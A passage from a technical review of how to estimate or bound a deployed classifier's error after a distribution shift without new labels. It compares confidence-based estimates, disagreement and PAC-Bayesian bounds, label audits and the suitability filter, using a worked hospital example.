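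Covariate shift and overlap may well hold here, since the lungs are visible in every image and the label depends on them in the same way at both hospitals. Conflicting images, such as a marked image with healthy lungs, make up 6% of the source and 94% of the target. Reweighting on the lungs and the marker together would give these images a weight of 15.7 and recover the 94% error. The estimators can't do this because they use only the classifier's outputs, which don't depend on the lungs.

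The result is quite different if the classifier also gives some weight to the lungs. Conflicting images then tend to lower its confidence, so more of them fall below the threshold. Garg and colleagues prove, for a simple model with one reliable and one reversible feature, that if the classifier gives some weight to the reliable feature, thresholded confidence gives the right accuracy however far the reversible feature shifts. The proof needs the reliable feature to keep the same range of values. If its strongest values disappear from the target, the method overestimates accuracy.

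### When accuracy trends break

Agreement-on-the-line depends on a regular relation between source and target accuracy, and later work has found exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed on several real datasets that models with higher source accuracy can have lower target accuracy. In those cases, choosing models by source accuracy misses the ones that do best on the target data.

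Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can become almost inverse when models memorise wrongly labelled training cases and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the task. Collecting more data may make this worse, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset.

The trend can also be a product of averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for coherent subsets of the target data on which the trend breaks down, and found such subsets across widely used benchmarks. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, in chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the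 worst on up to 75% of patients at another, which the average over all the second hospital's patients did not show.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy follows a line on popular benchmarks because they lack shifts like the reversed marker, in which a misleading feature does real harm. If that is right, any estimator's good average results on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how it will perform at a site where a shortcut has stopped working.

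### Newer estimates and other measures

Most of the tests above are several years old. A more recent one, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), introduces a tool called MOVAL. It fits a separate threshold or temperature for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

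The classification tests covered 197 shifts, including seven collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. Using a separate threshold for each class cut the average miss of thresholded confidence, after temperature scaling, from 4.5 to 2.9 points. In a test where the target contained only the two rarest classes, it cut the average miss from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large. Averaging several estimators gave a miss of 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method, but the team chose a different combination for each task and measure.

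A hospital may care more about recall, the share of disease cases the classifier catches, than about accuracy. The estimates were much worse for recall, with the combined estimate off by 15.8 points on average. A tool that estimates accuracy closely can therefore be of little use for estimating recall.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, where the patients are comparable and the labels keep the same meaning. They state that they assume calibration transfers from source to target, and advise checking this on a small labelled target sample when the shift is severe.

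The evidence on text is thinner. Garg and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to classify comments and product reviews. On the reviews, estimates from average confidence were off by about 2.5 points and estimates from disagreement between two copies by about 17, perhaps because copies that start from the same pretrained model make the same mistakes. On CivilComments, average confidence was off by 11.0 points in the first paper and 1.5 in the second, so a method's accuracy can depend heavily on the test setup. These results are a poor guide to today's far larger language models, which usually write out an answer instead of giving one probability per class.

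### Ordering models and sites

Error estimates can all be too low and still rank sites correctly. Suppose the estimates for three clinics are 8%, 11% and 19%, and each is two thirds of the true error. An operator who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the second clinic meets a 12% limit, but would be right to label cases from the third clinic first.

Baek and colleagues tested this kind of ordering on one image classifier, using a benchmark of photographs with many kinds of corruption at several strengths. The rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.995, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Their method can also help choose between models. If agreement lies on a line, accuracy probably does too, and the model with the highest source accuracy is a sensible choice. Guillory and colleagues suggest using the difference of confidences to direct data collection towards the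 hardest kinds of input.

Ranking datasets by estimated accuracy is less reliable when they have different kinds of shift. On BREEDS, Garg and colleagues found that the relation between estimated and true accuracy differed between familiar and new subgroups. A clinic with blurry images and a clinic with a new kind of patient could therefore get the same accuracy estimate but have very different error rates.

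Lu and colleagues found that underestimates of the error were far more common than overestimates, so a high estimate is a better reason to act than a low estimate is to do nothing. If an operator audited sites in order of estimated error, highest first, the hospital with the reversed marker would come last because its estimate is 6%. The operator should therefore also reserve some labels for randomly chosen sites.

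## Judging how tight and how reliable the bounds are

Operators want to know how far a bound or estimate usually is from the true error, and how often it is too low. Researchers measure both on shifted datasets that have labels. They compute the bound or estimate without the target labels, then use those labels to calculate the true error and compare.

### Three measures

Let U be the number a method gives for one shift, and e the true target error there.

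- The average gap is the mean of |U − e| over all the test shifts.
- The validity rate is the share of shifts on which U is at least e.
- The average miss is the mean of e − U over the shifts on which U was too low.

A low average gap can hide many failures because it counts an estimate that is 7 points too high the same as one that is 7 points too low. Suppose the true error is 15% and the operator's limit is 12%. With an estimate of 22%, the operator correctly concludes that the classifier may be over the limit, but with an estimate of 8%, the operator passes it. An unbiased estimate falls below the true error on roughly half of all shifts, so a good estimate should have a validity rate near 50%. A rate far below 50% means that the method usually underestimates the error.

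The three measures together also give the average signed gap, which is positive if the method tends to overstate the error:

signed gap = average gap − 2 × (1 − validity rate) × average miss.

The average gap adds the undershoots to the overshoots, so taking the undershoots away twice leaves the overshoots minus the undershoots.

Some comparisons use none of these. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) ranks 12 label-free measures on four image datasets by R², the share of the variation in true accuracy that a fitted line explains. Measures that combine confidence with how evenly the predictions spread over the classes generally did best. But R² can be a perfect 1 even when a method understates every error by half, for example by giving 5%, 10% and 15% when the true errors are 10%, 20% and 30%.

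### Twenty-five bounds that nobody had computed

Most of the classical bounds were published without being computed on a real problem, so the original papers don't show how tight they are. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none had been computed in full in its original paper. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, usually some form of the joint error. Sixteen are intractable for neural networks, in most cases because they require a maximum over every model in a class.

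Even when covariate shift and overlap hold, 22 of the 25 bounds contain a term that cannot be measured, and two of the other three contain measures of a network's flexibility that cannot be computed either. The only bound usable as published was the PAC-Bayesian bound of Germain and colleagues that multiplies shared mistakes by the largest importance weight. Breitholtz and Johansson rebuilt the other two ideas in PAC-Bayesian form, one as an importance-weighted bound and the other as a bound that adds the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between old and new inputs. For comparison, they included the second bound of Germain and colleagues and supplied the target labels it requires.

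They then designed two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by construction.

The first uses handwritten digits, some on plain backgrounds and some blended into patches of photographs. In the source, photographic backgrounds appeared in one twelfth of the zeros, two twelfths of the ones, and so on up to ten twelfths of the nines. The target contained the remaining images. The classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A zero on a photographic background was about 11 times as common in the target as in the source, and no other kind of image had a larger weight.

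The second uses chest X-rays from two public collections, and the classifier had to pick out the X-rays with no finding. The source was all of the first collection plus a fifth of the second, 246,072 images in total, and the target was the remaining 89,696 images of the second. The largest weight was again about 11, because the second collection supplied about one in eleven source images and all of the target images.

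In their plain form all four bounds exceeded 100% on both tasks. The importance-weighted bound shows why. With m labelled cases and a largest weight M, it is

average target error ≤ (1/γ) × weighted source error + M · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m),

where γ is any number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. KL measures how far training has moved the network's weights from a distribution chosen beforehand, the prior. Take made-up values of m = 50,000, γ = 1/2, δ = 0.01 and a weighted error of 3%. If the prior ignores the data, a trained network ends up far from it, and KL might be 5,000. Without a shift (M = 1) the bound is then 6% + 20% = 26%. With M = 11 it is 6% + 220%. So a shift multiplies whatever looseness the bound already had.

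The remedy is a prior that has seen some data:

1. Set aside part of the training data, for example 30%.
2. Train the network on that part for one pass, and centre the prior on the resulting weights.
3. Continue training from there on all the data, and centre the final distribution on the weights at the end.
4. Compute the bound on the data that played no part in step 2.

The two distributions are now close together. If KL drops to 50 in the made-up example, the bound falls from 226% to 8.4%.

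This tightened all four bounds a great deal on both tasks, and some became useful. The bound that used the target labels was the lowest, followed closely by the importance-weighted bound, which was the best one an operator could compute. The multiplicative bound was looser because it applies the factor of 11 to every shared mistake, including mistakes on images that became rarer. The fourth bound started from a large distance between old and new inputs, which training the classifier doesn't reduce.

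The bounds tended to be lower for network designs that did better on the target data, so they might help in choosing a model. They did not help decide when to stop training, because the KL divergence keeps growing during training and the lowest bound rarely coincided with the lowest target error.

These results are close to the best case, because Breitholtz and Johansson treated the importance weights as perfectly known. They warn that even a small error in the weights may matter a lot. Enabe and Provasi later tested a bound of the same family with estimated weights on six real shifts, and the median validity rate was 70%.

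The guarantee also limits only the average error of a random mix of networks, each made by adding noise to the trained network's weights. Any single network has probability zero in that mix, including the trained network itself, which the operator would naturally deploy. To be covered, the operator would have to draw a fresh noisy network for each case.

A method that issues no certificate isn't always too loose. Liu and colleagues' method issued none on the one real shift they tested. When they checked afterwards with labelled evaluation data, the classifier apparently could not have answered the required share of questions within any error limit they tried, up to 20%, so issuing no certificate was probably correct.

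### Eleven image datasets

The largest comparison of label-free bounds and estimates on the same shifts is in the published version of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper. They used 11 image datasets, including everyday objects, drawings, satellite images and tumour slides. They trained standard image classifiers in five ways, two of which were domain-adversarial. All the estimates used temperature scaling, and the bounds used δ = 0.01.

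| Method | Average gap | Validity rate | Average miss | Average gap, adversarial | Validity rate, adversarial | Average miss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10.0% | 11.9 | 10.9 | 3.3% | 11.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.6 | 16.7% | 12.4 | 10.8 | 1.7% | 11.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 28.9% | 8.2 | 8.5 | 13.3% | 9.7 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 7.0 | 25.5% | 8.6 | 8.1 | 16.7% | 9.5 |
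| Disagreement bound, features | 28.1 | 100% | none | 19.2 | 100% | none |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 14.9 | 98.9% | 0.1 | 9.5 | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.9 | 75.6% | 7.7 | 6.4 | 43.3% | 8.9 |

(Gaps and misses are in percentage points. The last three columns are for domain-adversarial training.)

The two best estimates came within about 7 points of the truth on average, but they were safe on only 26% and 29% of shifts. Thresholded confidence was off by less than 3 points when it was too high and by more than 8 when it was too low, with a signed gap of about −5 points overall. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to the estimators' reliance on the outputs of the model they are judging. It proposes adding a second, general-purpose model as an outside reference.

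The logit bound failed in about one of every 90 tests on ordinarily trained networks, and then by a tenth of a point. But it was on average 15 points above the true error. With a gap that large, the bound would exceed a 12% limit even if the classifier made no mistakes. The feature bound never failed, but its gap was 28 points.

For domain-adversarial networks, the logit bound held on only 75% of tests. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure because domain-adversarial training hides the shift. The feature bound held on every test, so it seems to be the only one of the two worth computing for these networks.

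At intermediate settings, the validity rate falls quite steeply as the gap narrows. Rosenfeld and Garg also computed the bound from the features' main components and kept only results whose training score, which reflects how easily the critic learned, passed a threshold. The average gap was 14 points and the validity rate 96% at a threshold of 0.95, 13 points and 88% at 0.9, and 10 points and 73% at 0.8.

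### How much of the safety comes from the sampling term

Without the sampling term, the logit bound failed on about 24% of the ordinary tests, by 7.7 points on average (last row of the table).

The formula for the signed gap gives the term's average size. Without the term, the signed gap is 8.9 − 2 × 24.4% × 7.7, or about 5 points. With it, the signed gap is 14.9, so the term added about 10 points on average, two thirds of the gap. For an operator with 5,000 old and 5,000 new cases, the term is only 4.8 points, less than half the margin behind the 98.9%.

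Whether that matters depends on why the bound failed without the term. Slightly more than a fifth of the shifts had fewer than 500 target cases. The smallest had 68, and at that size a measured error rate has a standard error of up to 6 points, so misses of this size can be luck, and they would shrink along with the term as samples grow. With several thousand cases, a miss of 7.7 points can't be luck. The critic must then have disagreed with the classifier less than the true labels do, which means the assumption was false and the term happened to be large enough to make up the difference. Rosenfeld and Garg lean towards the first explanation, arguing that their bound's failures come from the random draw and the older estimates' failures come from the shifts themselves. The averages are compatible with a mixture of luck and false assumptions.

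The same calculation gives a more worrying result for the overlap-aware variant. Mishra and Liu reran the comparison on the released image data and added one text dataset. On ordinarily trained networks, their variant cut the average gap of the logit bound from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the validity rate fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, or from roughly one failure in 91 tests to roughly six.

The extra failures were mild. When only the new variant failed, it was about 2.5 points below the true error, while the original bound was 5.4 points above it. For domain-adversarial networks, the variant had a smaller gap (7.4 points versus 8.8) and about the same validity rate (73% versus 75%). But when it failed, it was too low by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the original.

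Without the sampling term, the overlap-aware bound was valid on 49% of the ordinary tests, with an average gap of 9.4 points and an average miss of 8.0. Its signed gap is therefore only about 1 point, close to what an unbiased estimate would give. Nearly all of its safety margin comes from the sampling term, which shrinks as data accumulates. If the critic behaves the same way on larger samples, the bound's validity rate should fall towards one half. Mishra and Liu's variant may well be the better estimate, but I'd trust the original more as a bound.

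### Failures at small δ

Rosenfeld and Garg also varied δ from 0 to 20% and checked whether the share of failures stayed below it. It did for the ordinarily trained networks. Mishra and Liu found that their variant's share of failures exceeded δ over a small range of δ values.

Marchant and colleagues reran the original experiments with the original code on 130 pairs of shift and model, once with Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss for the critic and once with their own. The new loss kept the bound's failure rate closer to δ for most values of δ, but with both losses the rate exceeded δ when δ was small. The pairs include domain-adversarial networks, which probably account for some of the excess.

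A false assumption would produce this pattern, because δ doesn't account for that kind of error. Suppose the assumption is badly false on 3% of shifts. At δ = 10%, those failures fall within the allowed rate and go unnoticed. At δ = 0.1%, they far exceed it. Lowering δ doesn't remove them, because the sampling term grows only slowly as δ shrinks (from 4.8 points at 1% to 5.9 at 0.1% in the running example). Small values of δ therefore test the assumption more strictly, and a validity rate of 90% at δ = 10% is weak evidence for it.

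In their test with hostile target data, Marchant and colleagues altered none, an eighth, a quarter or half of the target images in eight of the datasets. Their loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses they compared in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered, and in all cases when half were. This result only ranks the losses, so even the largest of the three discrepancies can be smaller than the true one.

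### What a validity rate says about the next shift

"Valid on 98.9% of shifts" does not mean the bound has a 98.9% chance of holding on the next shift, because the next shift is not a random draw from the same collection as the test shifts, and the tests are not independent.

How reliable the bound appears depends on how many of the tests are independent. Mishra and Liu list 30 shifts in the ten image datasets that Rosenfeld and Garg released. With three ordinary training methods, that makes 90 tests, which fits the published percentages, so each shift appears three times with different networks. One failure in 90 independent tests would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. If only the shifts are independent, one failure in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to 15%. If only the datasets are independent, one failure in ten is compatible with a rate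 of up to 39%, and even ten may be too many, since four of the datasets are BREEDS tasks that all come from ImageNet.

The choice of shifts is the harder problem, because no confidence interval can account for it. Researchers picked these datasets because they were public, labelled and already in use. Many of the shifts are artificial, such as added fog or motion blur, or dog breeds deliberately split between source and target. In nearly all of them an image's correct label stays the same, so the collection hardly tests for concept shift, which the disagreement bound can't detect anyway. An operator's next shift will instead be one that arose from a change at the site and set off an alarm.

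Nearly all the tests are on images, too. The one text dataset in Mishra and Liu's comparison consists of online comments that people labelled toxic or not toxic. The target was the comments tagged as mentioning Black people, and the source was the rest. The classifier's error rose from about 25% on the source to about 35% on the target. The original bound was about 42% and the overlap-aware bound about 37%, so both held. But this is only one shift, and the classifier was a linear model on top of BERT, a language model from 2018.

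Design choices can also inflate benchmark rates. Rosenfeld and Garg chose logits after comparing them with features and principal components on these same shifts. They also had a theoretical reason, but the 98.9% may still be partly due to picking the setting that did well on these data. This concern applies less to the feature bound's 100%.

One experiment does imitate the step to an unfamiliar dataset. Rosenfeld and Garg asked whether the older estimates could be made safe by adding a margin learned from past shifts:

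1. Leave out one dataset.
2. On the others, find the constant to add to each estimate (or the factor to multiply it by) that would have made a chosen share of them valid.
3. Apply the adjustment to the shifts of the dataset left out.
4. Repeat for every dataset, and count how often the adjusted numbers were valid.

The four estimates reached 91% to 94% validity when the target was 95%, and 96% to 98% when it was 99%. So a margin learned on nine or ten datasets fell only one to four points short of its target validity on the next one, although that was another image benchmark of the same general kind.

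Adding a constant made the estimates much looser. Thresholded confidence with an added constant, aimed at 95%, had a validity rate of 94.4% and an average gap of 15.0 points, the same gap as the disagreement bound on logits. It failed about five times and the disagreement bound once, but I wouldn't make much of a difference of four tests. The size of the misses matters more, since the adjusted estimate was too low by nearly 9 points on average when it failed. Aiming for 99% roughly doubled the gap, to 30.9 points.

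A validity rate is also an average over shifts that may have little in common. In Enabe and Provasi's tests, the rate on a single shift ranged from 0% to 100%, and no operator faced the 70% average. Rosenfeld and Garg's table has a similar split by training method. The logit bound's validity rate is 98.9% with ordinary training and 75% with domain-adversarial training, so only the 75% applies to an operator with a domain-adversarial network. Other splits that nobody has looked for yet may matter as much.

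Rosenfeld and Garg write that success on all the tested shifts only suggests that the assumption is reasonable, and that the assumption has to be simple enough for someone to judge in advance when it will fail. In a footnote, they trace back to Hume the general problem of whether to trust a black box because it has always been right so far. Han and colleagues reach a similar position from the theory of prediction sets. They want people deploying a model to first state how the old and new data are related.

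## Deciding whether to keep the classifier running after a shift alarm

After a shift alarm, the operator can keep the classifier running, restrict it to some cases, audit it by labelling a sample of new cases, or stop it. Published validity rates for label-free error bounds were measured on other shifts, so they may not apply to this one. A low bound can justify continuing or restricting, but a high bound can't justify stopping by itself, because the actual error may be much lower than the bound.

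### The order of the steps

Each step is easy to bend once the operator knows the result of a later one, so the order matters.

1. Fix the tolerable error, the failure probability δ and the groups before looking at the new data. The limit should depend on what would replace the classifier. A limit of 12% may make sense if staff working by hand get 9% of cases wrong and take three days longer, but not if they get 2% wrong in the same time.
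2. Find out what changed, write down the assumption that follows from it, and name the person who vouches for that assumption.
3. Run the checks that could refute the assumption, such as comparing old and new inputs within each group.
4. Compute the bound that fits the assumption. Also work out how badly the assumption would have to fail before the error passed the limit.
5. Compare the bound with the limit. If it is lower, continue, and schedule a small audit anyway. If one group pushes it over the limit, take the classifier off that group. If the cause lies elsewhere, or nobody will vouch for the assumption, audit. If the audit fails, or the labels would come too late to prevent serious harm, stop.

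The person in step 2 should know the site. A referrals manager can confirm that a new contract brings in more of the same kind of patient, which a data scientist usually can't judge from the inputs. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that after an alarm the hospital involve the model's developer, healthcare staff, IT staff and statisticians in finding the root cause and then deciding whether to correct anything. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that monitoring needs an owner and "stop rules", because without regular audits a model can stay in use while its performance worsens unnoticed.

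### The verdict in the running example

The operator's limit is 12%, and the old group error rates imply a target error of 11.6%. The table lists the bounds from the earlier sections, all computed with δ = 0.01.

| Method | Assumption | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Domain divergence | Small joint error λ | 46% + λ |
| Worst group, exact limit | Same cases inside each group, any mix | 23.1% |
| Disagreement, critic rejects a fifth of C | The critic is at least as bad for the classifier as the true labels | 19% |
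| Reweighting, empirical Bernstein | Covariate shift, exact weights | 15.9% |
| Optimal transport, estimated slope | Smooth error rate | about 15% |
| Disagreement, critic rejects a tenth of C | As above, but false here | 15% |
| Group error rates, exact limits | Subpopulation shift | 14.9% |
| Rejection sampling, exact limit | Covariate shift, exact weights | 14.2% |
| Overlap-aware disagreement, all groups in the overlap | Mistakes make up no larger a share of the overlap, false here | 10.8% |
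| Reweighting, weights clipped at 3 | Clipping does no harm, false here | 9.9% |

The classifier's true error is 11.6%, which is within the 12% limit, but no bound reliably certifies this. The two bounds below 12% are also below 11.6%, so they are wrong. Every valid method needs a wider margin than 0.4 points to certify the limit.

Restricting the classifier to groups A and B works. It keeps 1,000 cases from A and 1,500 from B, and the exact group limits bound its error at 0.4 × 5.1% + 0.6 × 7.9% = 6.8%. Staff then handle group C, which is half of all cases. They could take fewer, but they would still need a little over 1,300 of the 2,500 cases from C, picked at random, to bring the bound down to 12%.

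### A shift that the bound can clear

Now suppose the new mix is 80% A, 15% B and 5% C. On 5,000 cases, any reasonable test will raise an alarm, since A's share has risen 20 points. But the classifier is best at A, so if the error rates within the groups are unchanged, the target error falls from 6% to 5%.

The group bound shows that this shift is tolerable. It is 8.5% with Hoeffding's limits (0.8 × 7.1% + 0.15 × 10.4% + 0.05 × 25.6%) and 6.4% with the exact limits. The transport bound with an estimated slope is 11%, which barely passes because it doesn't account for the cases having moved towards the easiest group. The domain-divergence bound is 26% + λ, which fails. The disagreement bound is at least 10.8% with these sample sizes, so it passes only if the critic's discrepancy is at most 1.2 points.

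Step 4 also involves working out how badly the assumption would have to fail for the error to pass 12%. Even if the classifier got every case from C wrong, the bound with the exact limits for A and B would be 10.3%. A alone could push the error past 12% only if its error rate tripled, from 4% to nearly 13%. A manager who vouches for this shift therefore doesn't have to be right about C, and can be somewhat wrong about A. The running example has almost no margin, because the error would pass 12% if C's error rate rose from 18% to 18.8%.

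### Whether a bound should settle the matter

Much of the case for trusting a bound is that, with large samples, alarms can go off for shifts that barely change the error. If C grew from 10% to 13% of 5,000 cases and A shrank to match, the difference would be nearly five standard errors, but the error would rise only from 6% to 6.4%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms when a shift does no damage. Nguyen and colleagues built a detector meant to react only to harmful shifts. It was the only one in their comparison that caught the harmful shifts on most datasets and stayed silent on most of the harmless shifts, though it raised false alarms on the rest. They regard that as the best that can realistically be expected of a monitor that uses features but no labels.

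Labels take time to collect, and stopping the classifier while waiting for them can also harm people. If a hospital switches off a classifier that puts urgent X-rays at the front of the queue, some urgent patients wait longer. If an operator stopped the classifier after every alarm, most of the shutdowns would be unnecessary.

Shift alarms on medical classifiers have occurred both with and without a loss of performance. The COVID-19 alarm that Kore and colleagues studied came without a loss. In their simulations, the alarm's sensitivity also had little to do with performance. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered it, while patients aged 65 and over had to increase by 30%, and the team couldn't explain the difference. They recommend paying for labels and measuring performance again when such an alarm goes off.

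In Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, the alarms were more often justified. 

The team replayed the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals through a model that predicts death within two weeks, and compared the model's outputs over time without using labels. The detector raised alarms when one hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer blood tests (used to look for heart failure and blood clots) it ran. Performance fell in several groups of patients. The AUROC dropped by 0.12 for respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. The detector found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test.

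The losses may have occurred because a missing test result came to mean something different. When doctors order fewer tests, they also test different patients than before, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome changes, and reweighting old cases cannot correct for that. Neither study gives a rate of harmful alarms, since both teams chose which events to examine.

The main argument against basing the decision on a bound alone is that δ covers only sampling error, while the alarm is itself some evidence that the bound's assumption about the shift has failed. Suppose the mix of known groups changes in 10% of months, an unmodelled change such as a new scanner or label definition occurs in 2%, and nothing changes in the other 88%. The detector catches every change and raises a false alarm in 1% of the months without one. Out of 1,000 months, about 129 then have an alarm, and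 20 of those have an unmodelled change. The assumption therefore fails in 2% of all months but in about 16% of the months with an alarm, which is when the operator relies on it.

Checks reduce the risk that the assumption is false, but that risk remains a bigger concern than δ. If a comparison of inputs within each group catches half of the unmodelled changes and wrongly rejects the assumption in 1% of cases where it holds, the assumption still has about an 8% chance of being false after passing the check. These rates are invented, but for any plausible rates the risk from the assumption is probably several times larger than a δ of 1%.

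A bound should decide whether the classifier keeps running only if the site's records explain the alarm, the checks pass, and the error would stay within the limit even if the assumption were noticeably wrong. The 80%, 15% and 5% mix meets that standard if someone can identify the contract that caused it. If nobody knows the cause, the assumption behind the calculation has no support.

### Auditing a random sample

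To measure the error directly, the operator gets correct labels for a random sample of target cases and counts the classifier's mistakes. If the true error were 12%, the chance of 13 or fewer mistakes in 200 cases would be 0.75%, and it would be lower for a higher error. So if the operator finds 13 or fewer, they can conclude with 99% confidence that the error is below 12%. Fourteen mistakes are too many, because the chance of 14 or fewer at 12% error is 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit.

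In general, n labels certify a limit r if the number of mistakes is at most the largest k for which

Σ_{i ≤ k} C(n, i) · r^i · (1 − r)^(n−i) ≤ δ.

For r = 12% and δ = 0.01 this gives the following.

| Labels | Most mistakes allowed | As a share | Chance of passing if the true error is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 44% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 87% |
| 500 | 43 | 8.6% | over 99% |
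| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | over 99% |

The calculation needs no assumption about the shift. It works for new scanners, new classes and labels whose meaning has changed, as long as the audit uses the new meaning. For the benign mix above, 200 labels would probably be enough.

The running example is harder. With a true error of 11.6%, an audit of 200 cases would pass only about 1% of the time, and it would need some 36,000 labels to have an even chance of passing. A typical audit of 200 would find 23 mistakes, which gives an upper limit of 17.8%, higher than the 14.9% from the group error rates. An audit would need about 630 random labels to reach 14.9%, so assuming subpopulation shift saves this operator about 630 labels when the assumption holds.

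An audit needs correct labels and a random sample, which rules out relying on cases that happened to get a follow-up or that a doctor complained about. Its result describes the period the sample came from, so if outcomes take six months to arrive, the audit shows how the classifier performed six months ago.

Some sites get labels with little extra work. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing a tool's output with the radiologist's final report where possible. However, a radiologist who saw the output before writing the report may have followed it, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. The statement also says that institutions could record the characteristics of their input images when they accept a model, and re-evaluate the model when those characteristics change.

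### Ways to reach a false pass

If an operator computes several bounds and uses the lowest, splitting δ among them corrects for choosing the lowest, as long as every assumption holds. With five bounds, each gets 0.002. But nothing similar corrects for false assumptions, and one bound is often lower than the rest because an assumption behind it is false, as with the lowest two in the running example. A disagreement bound may also be low because training missed the best critic, which Marchant and colleagues showed can happen.

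Reusing data causes the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. If the operator also used the 5,000 labelled source cases to choose the confidence threshold, or to retrain the classifier after the last alarm, the 6% is too low and so is every figure calculated from it. Redrawing the groups until the bound drops has a similar effect. The operator can safely reuse the group limits, however, because if they hold, they hold for every later mix of groups. Only the estimated shares need a new allowance for sampling error each time.

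Repeated looks matter more for audits. Suppose the operator labels 37 cases and, after each failure, extends the sample to 100, 200, 500 and then 1,000, stopping at the first pass in the table above. If the true error is 12%, the chance of a false pass can be up to 4% instead of 1%. An operator who plans ten separate audits and wants a total failure probability of 1% can give each a δ of 0.001, which lowers the number of mistakes allowed in 200 labels from 13 to 10. Methods that track the risk continuously, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, include such a correction.

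An acceptable average error can also hide an unacceptable error rate in one group. Under the benign mix, the classifier's average error is 6.4%, which is within the 12% limit, but it still gets 18% of C's cases wrong, as it did before the shift. The limit applies only to the average, so it never protected those customers. To protect them, the operator would need a limit for each group, and C would fail a 12% limit on the old data alone.

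The error rate weights all mistakes equally. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, used the outcomes of more than seven million veterans to evaluate a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to flag patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died in that period fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

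The published rates add up to an error of 10.1% in both years, because false alarms rose from 8.17% to 8.57% of patients while missed patients fell from 1.94% to 1.54%. Any valid bound on the error, and any audit of it, would have missed this change. Whether the model got worse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed patient is as bad as ten false alarms, the total harm fell by 13%, partly because fewer veterans had bad outcomes to miss. Staff who have to call every flagged patient might weigh the mistakes differently. The 10.1% error is also high, since a model that flagged nobody would have been wrong about only 3% to 4% of veterans.

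When false alarms and misses do different amounts of harm, the operator can set a separate limit for each and split δ between them. The group calculation works as before, with one table of old false alarms and one of old misses. Because misses are rare, their limits are wide.

### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turned the decision itself into a statistical test. An ordinary test presumes that nothing has changed, so a small sample favours carrying on. The filter presumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, and passes the classifier only if the data contradict that. Medical researchers use this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. The filter returns "suitable" or "inconclusive". It works as follows:

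1. On some labelled source cases, record whether the classifier was right, along with 12 signals from its outputs, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two scores.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the signals how likely the classifier is to be right.
3. Apply it to a second set of source cases and to the unlabelled target cases, and average the predictions on each.
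4. Test whether the target average is less than m below the source average, allowing a 5% chance of a false pass.

In the running example, m is 6 points. Suppose the regression underestimates group C's error as much as average thresholded confidence did, and estimates the target error at 8.8%. The estimated drop in accuracy is then 2.8 points, so the classifier passes. This verdict is correct, but the true drop of 5.6 points is only 0.4 points below m. If C's error rate had risen to 25% with the same classifier outputs, the true drop would be 9.1 points and the filter would still wrongly return "suitable".

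The guarantee therefore rests on the regression being calibrated, on average, on both source and target. If the regression overstates accuracy by a known amount on each, the test stays valid with a corrected margin:

m′ = m + (overstatement on the source) − (overstatement on the target).

In the example, the corrected margin is 3.2 points, and the estimated drop of 2.8 points is just within it. Pouget and colleagues say the filter offers no guarantee about false passes unless these overstatements are bounded. They suggest that the model's owner periodically measure the overstatements on a small labelled sample of the user's data. This is sensible, but with 200 labels the correction has a standard error of about 2 points, so an operator who has to rely on it gains little over a plain audit.

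They tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments, with a margin of zero and no correction. On satellite images from later years, it made the right decision 92% of the time, and its false-pass rate was 1.8%. In about 8,400 tests where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, it never passed the dataset. On cell images from new experiments, the false-pass rate was 3.1%, with an uncertainty of almost 9 points.

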